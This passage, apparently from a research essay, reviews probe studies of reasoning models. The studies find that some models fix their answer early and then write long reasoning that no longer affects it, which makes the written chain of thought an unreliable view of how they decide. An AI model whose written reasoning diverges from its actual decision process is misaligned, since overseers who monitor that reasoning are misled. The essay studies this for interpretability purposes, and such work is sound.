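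Difficulty matters in much larger models too. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared a probe with a second language model that tried to identify the first model's answer from its written reasoning alone. They measured the difference between the rates at which the two improved as the reasoning went on. A value near zero means the answer became clear inside the model and in the text at about the same rate. For DeepSeek R1, the value was 0.417 on a test that mostly requires recall and 0.012 on graduate-level science questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, the values were 0.435 and 0.227.

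In that study, probes that read one token at a time performed close to chance, and only probes that combined many tokens worked. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't reached an answer.

A successful probe can also mislead, because it may detect the word the model is about to write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* tested this at points where Qwen3.5-4B was about to name a wrong candidate for the first time and had not yet named the right one. A probe identified the upcoming candidate 96.6% of the time, but the eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. With a different model, task and type of probe, the eventual answer was easier to read than the next candidate, so not every probe has this problem. The problem would matter for the car wash, where a model may write "walk" several times while comparing the options.

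Reasoning can also affect the answer at first and then stop affecting it. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) examined three families of reasoning models and found a sharp point, often a single step, after which the probability of the final answer hardly changed. Altering the steps before that point changed the answer, and models often revised their early guesses. In some settings, up to 87% of the reasoning came after that point. A long, apparently careful comparison may therefore have no effect on the answer, even when the model did not decide before it began to write.

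These studies make early commitment plausible for the car wash error, but none of them tested it. The question is short and familiar, like the ones whose answers probes could predict in advance. But it also requires an inference, like the logical deductions, where the early signal was weaker. Even a clear early signal for "walk" would fit pattern matching and priority ordering equally well.

A probe could still help explain individual runs, such as the one where DeepSeek R1 switched from "drive" to "walk". If the probe detected "walk" throughout the run, R1 would have been favoring "walk" even while it wrote the right answer. If the signal changed only when R1 began to treat the question as a riddle, the written reasoning would accurately show when it went wrong.
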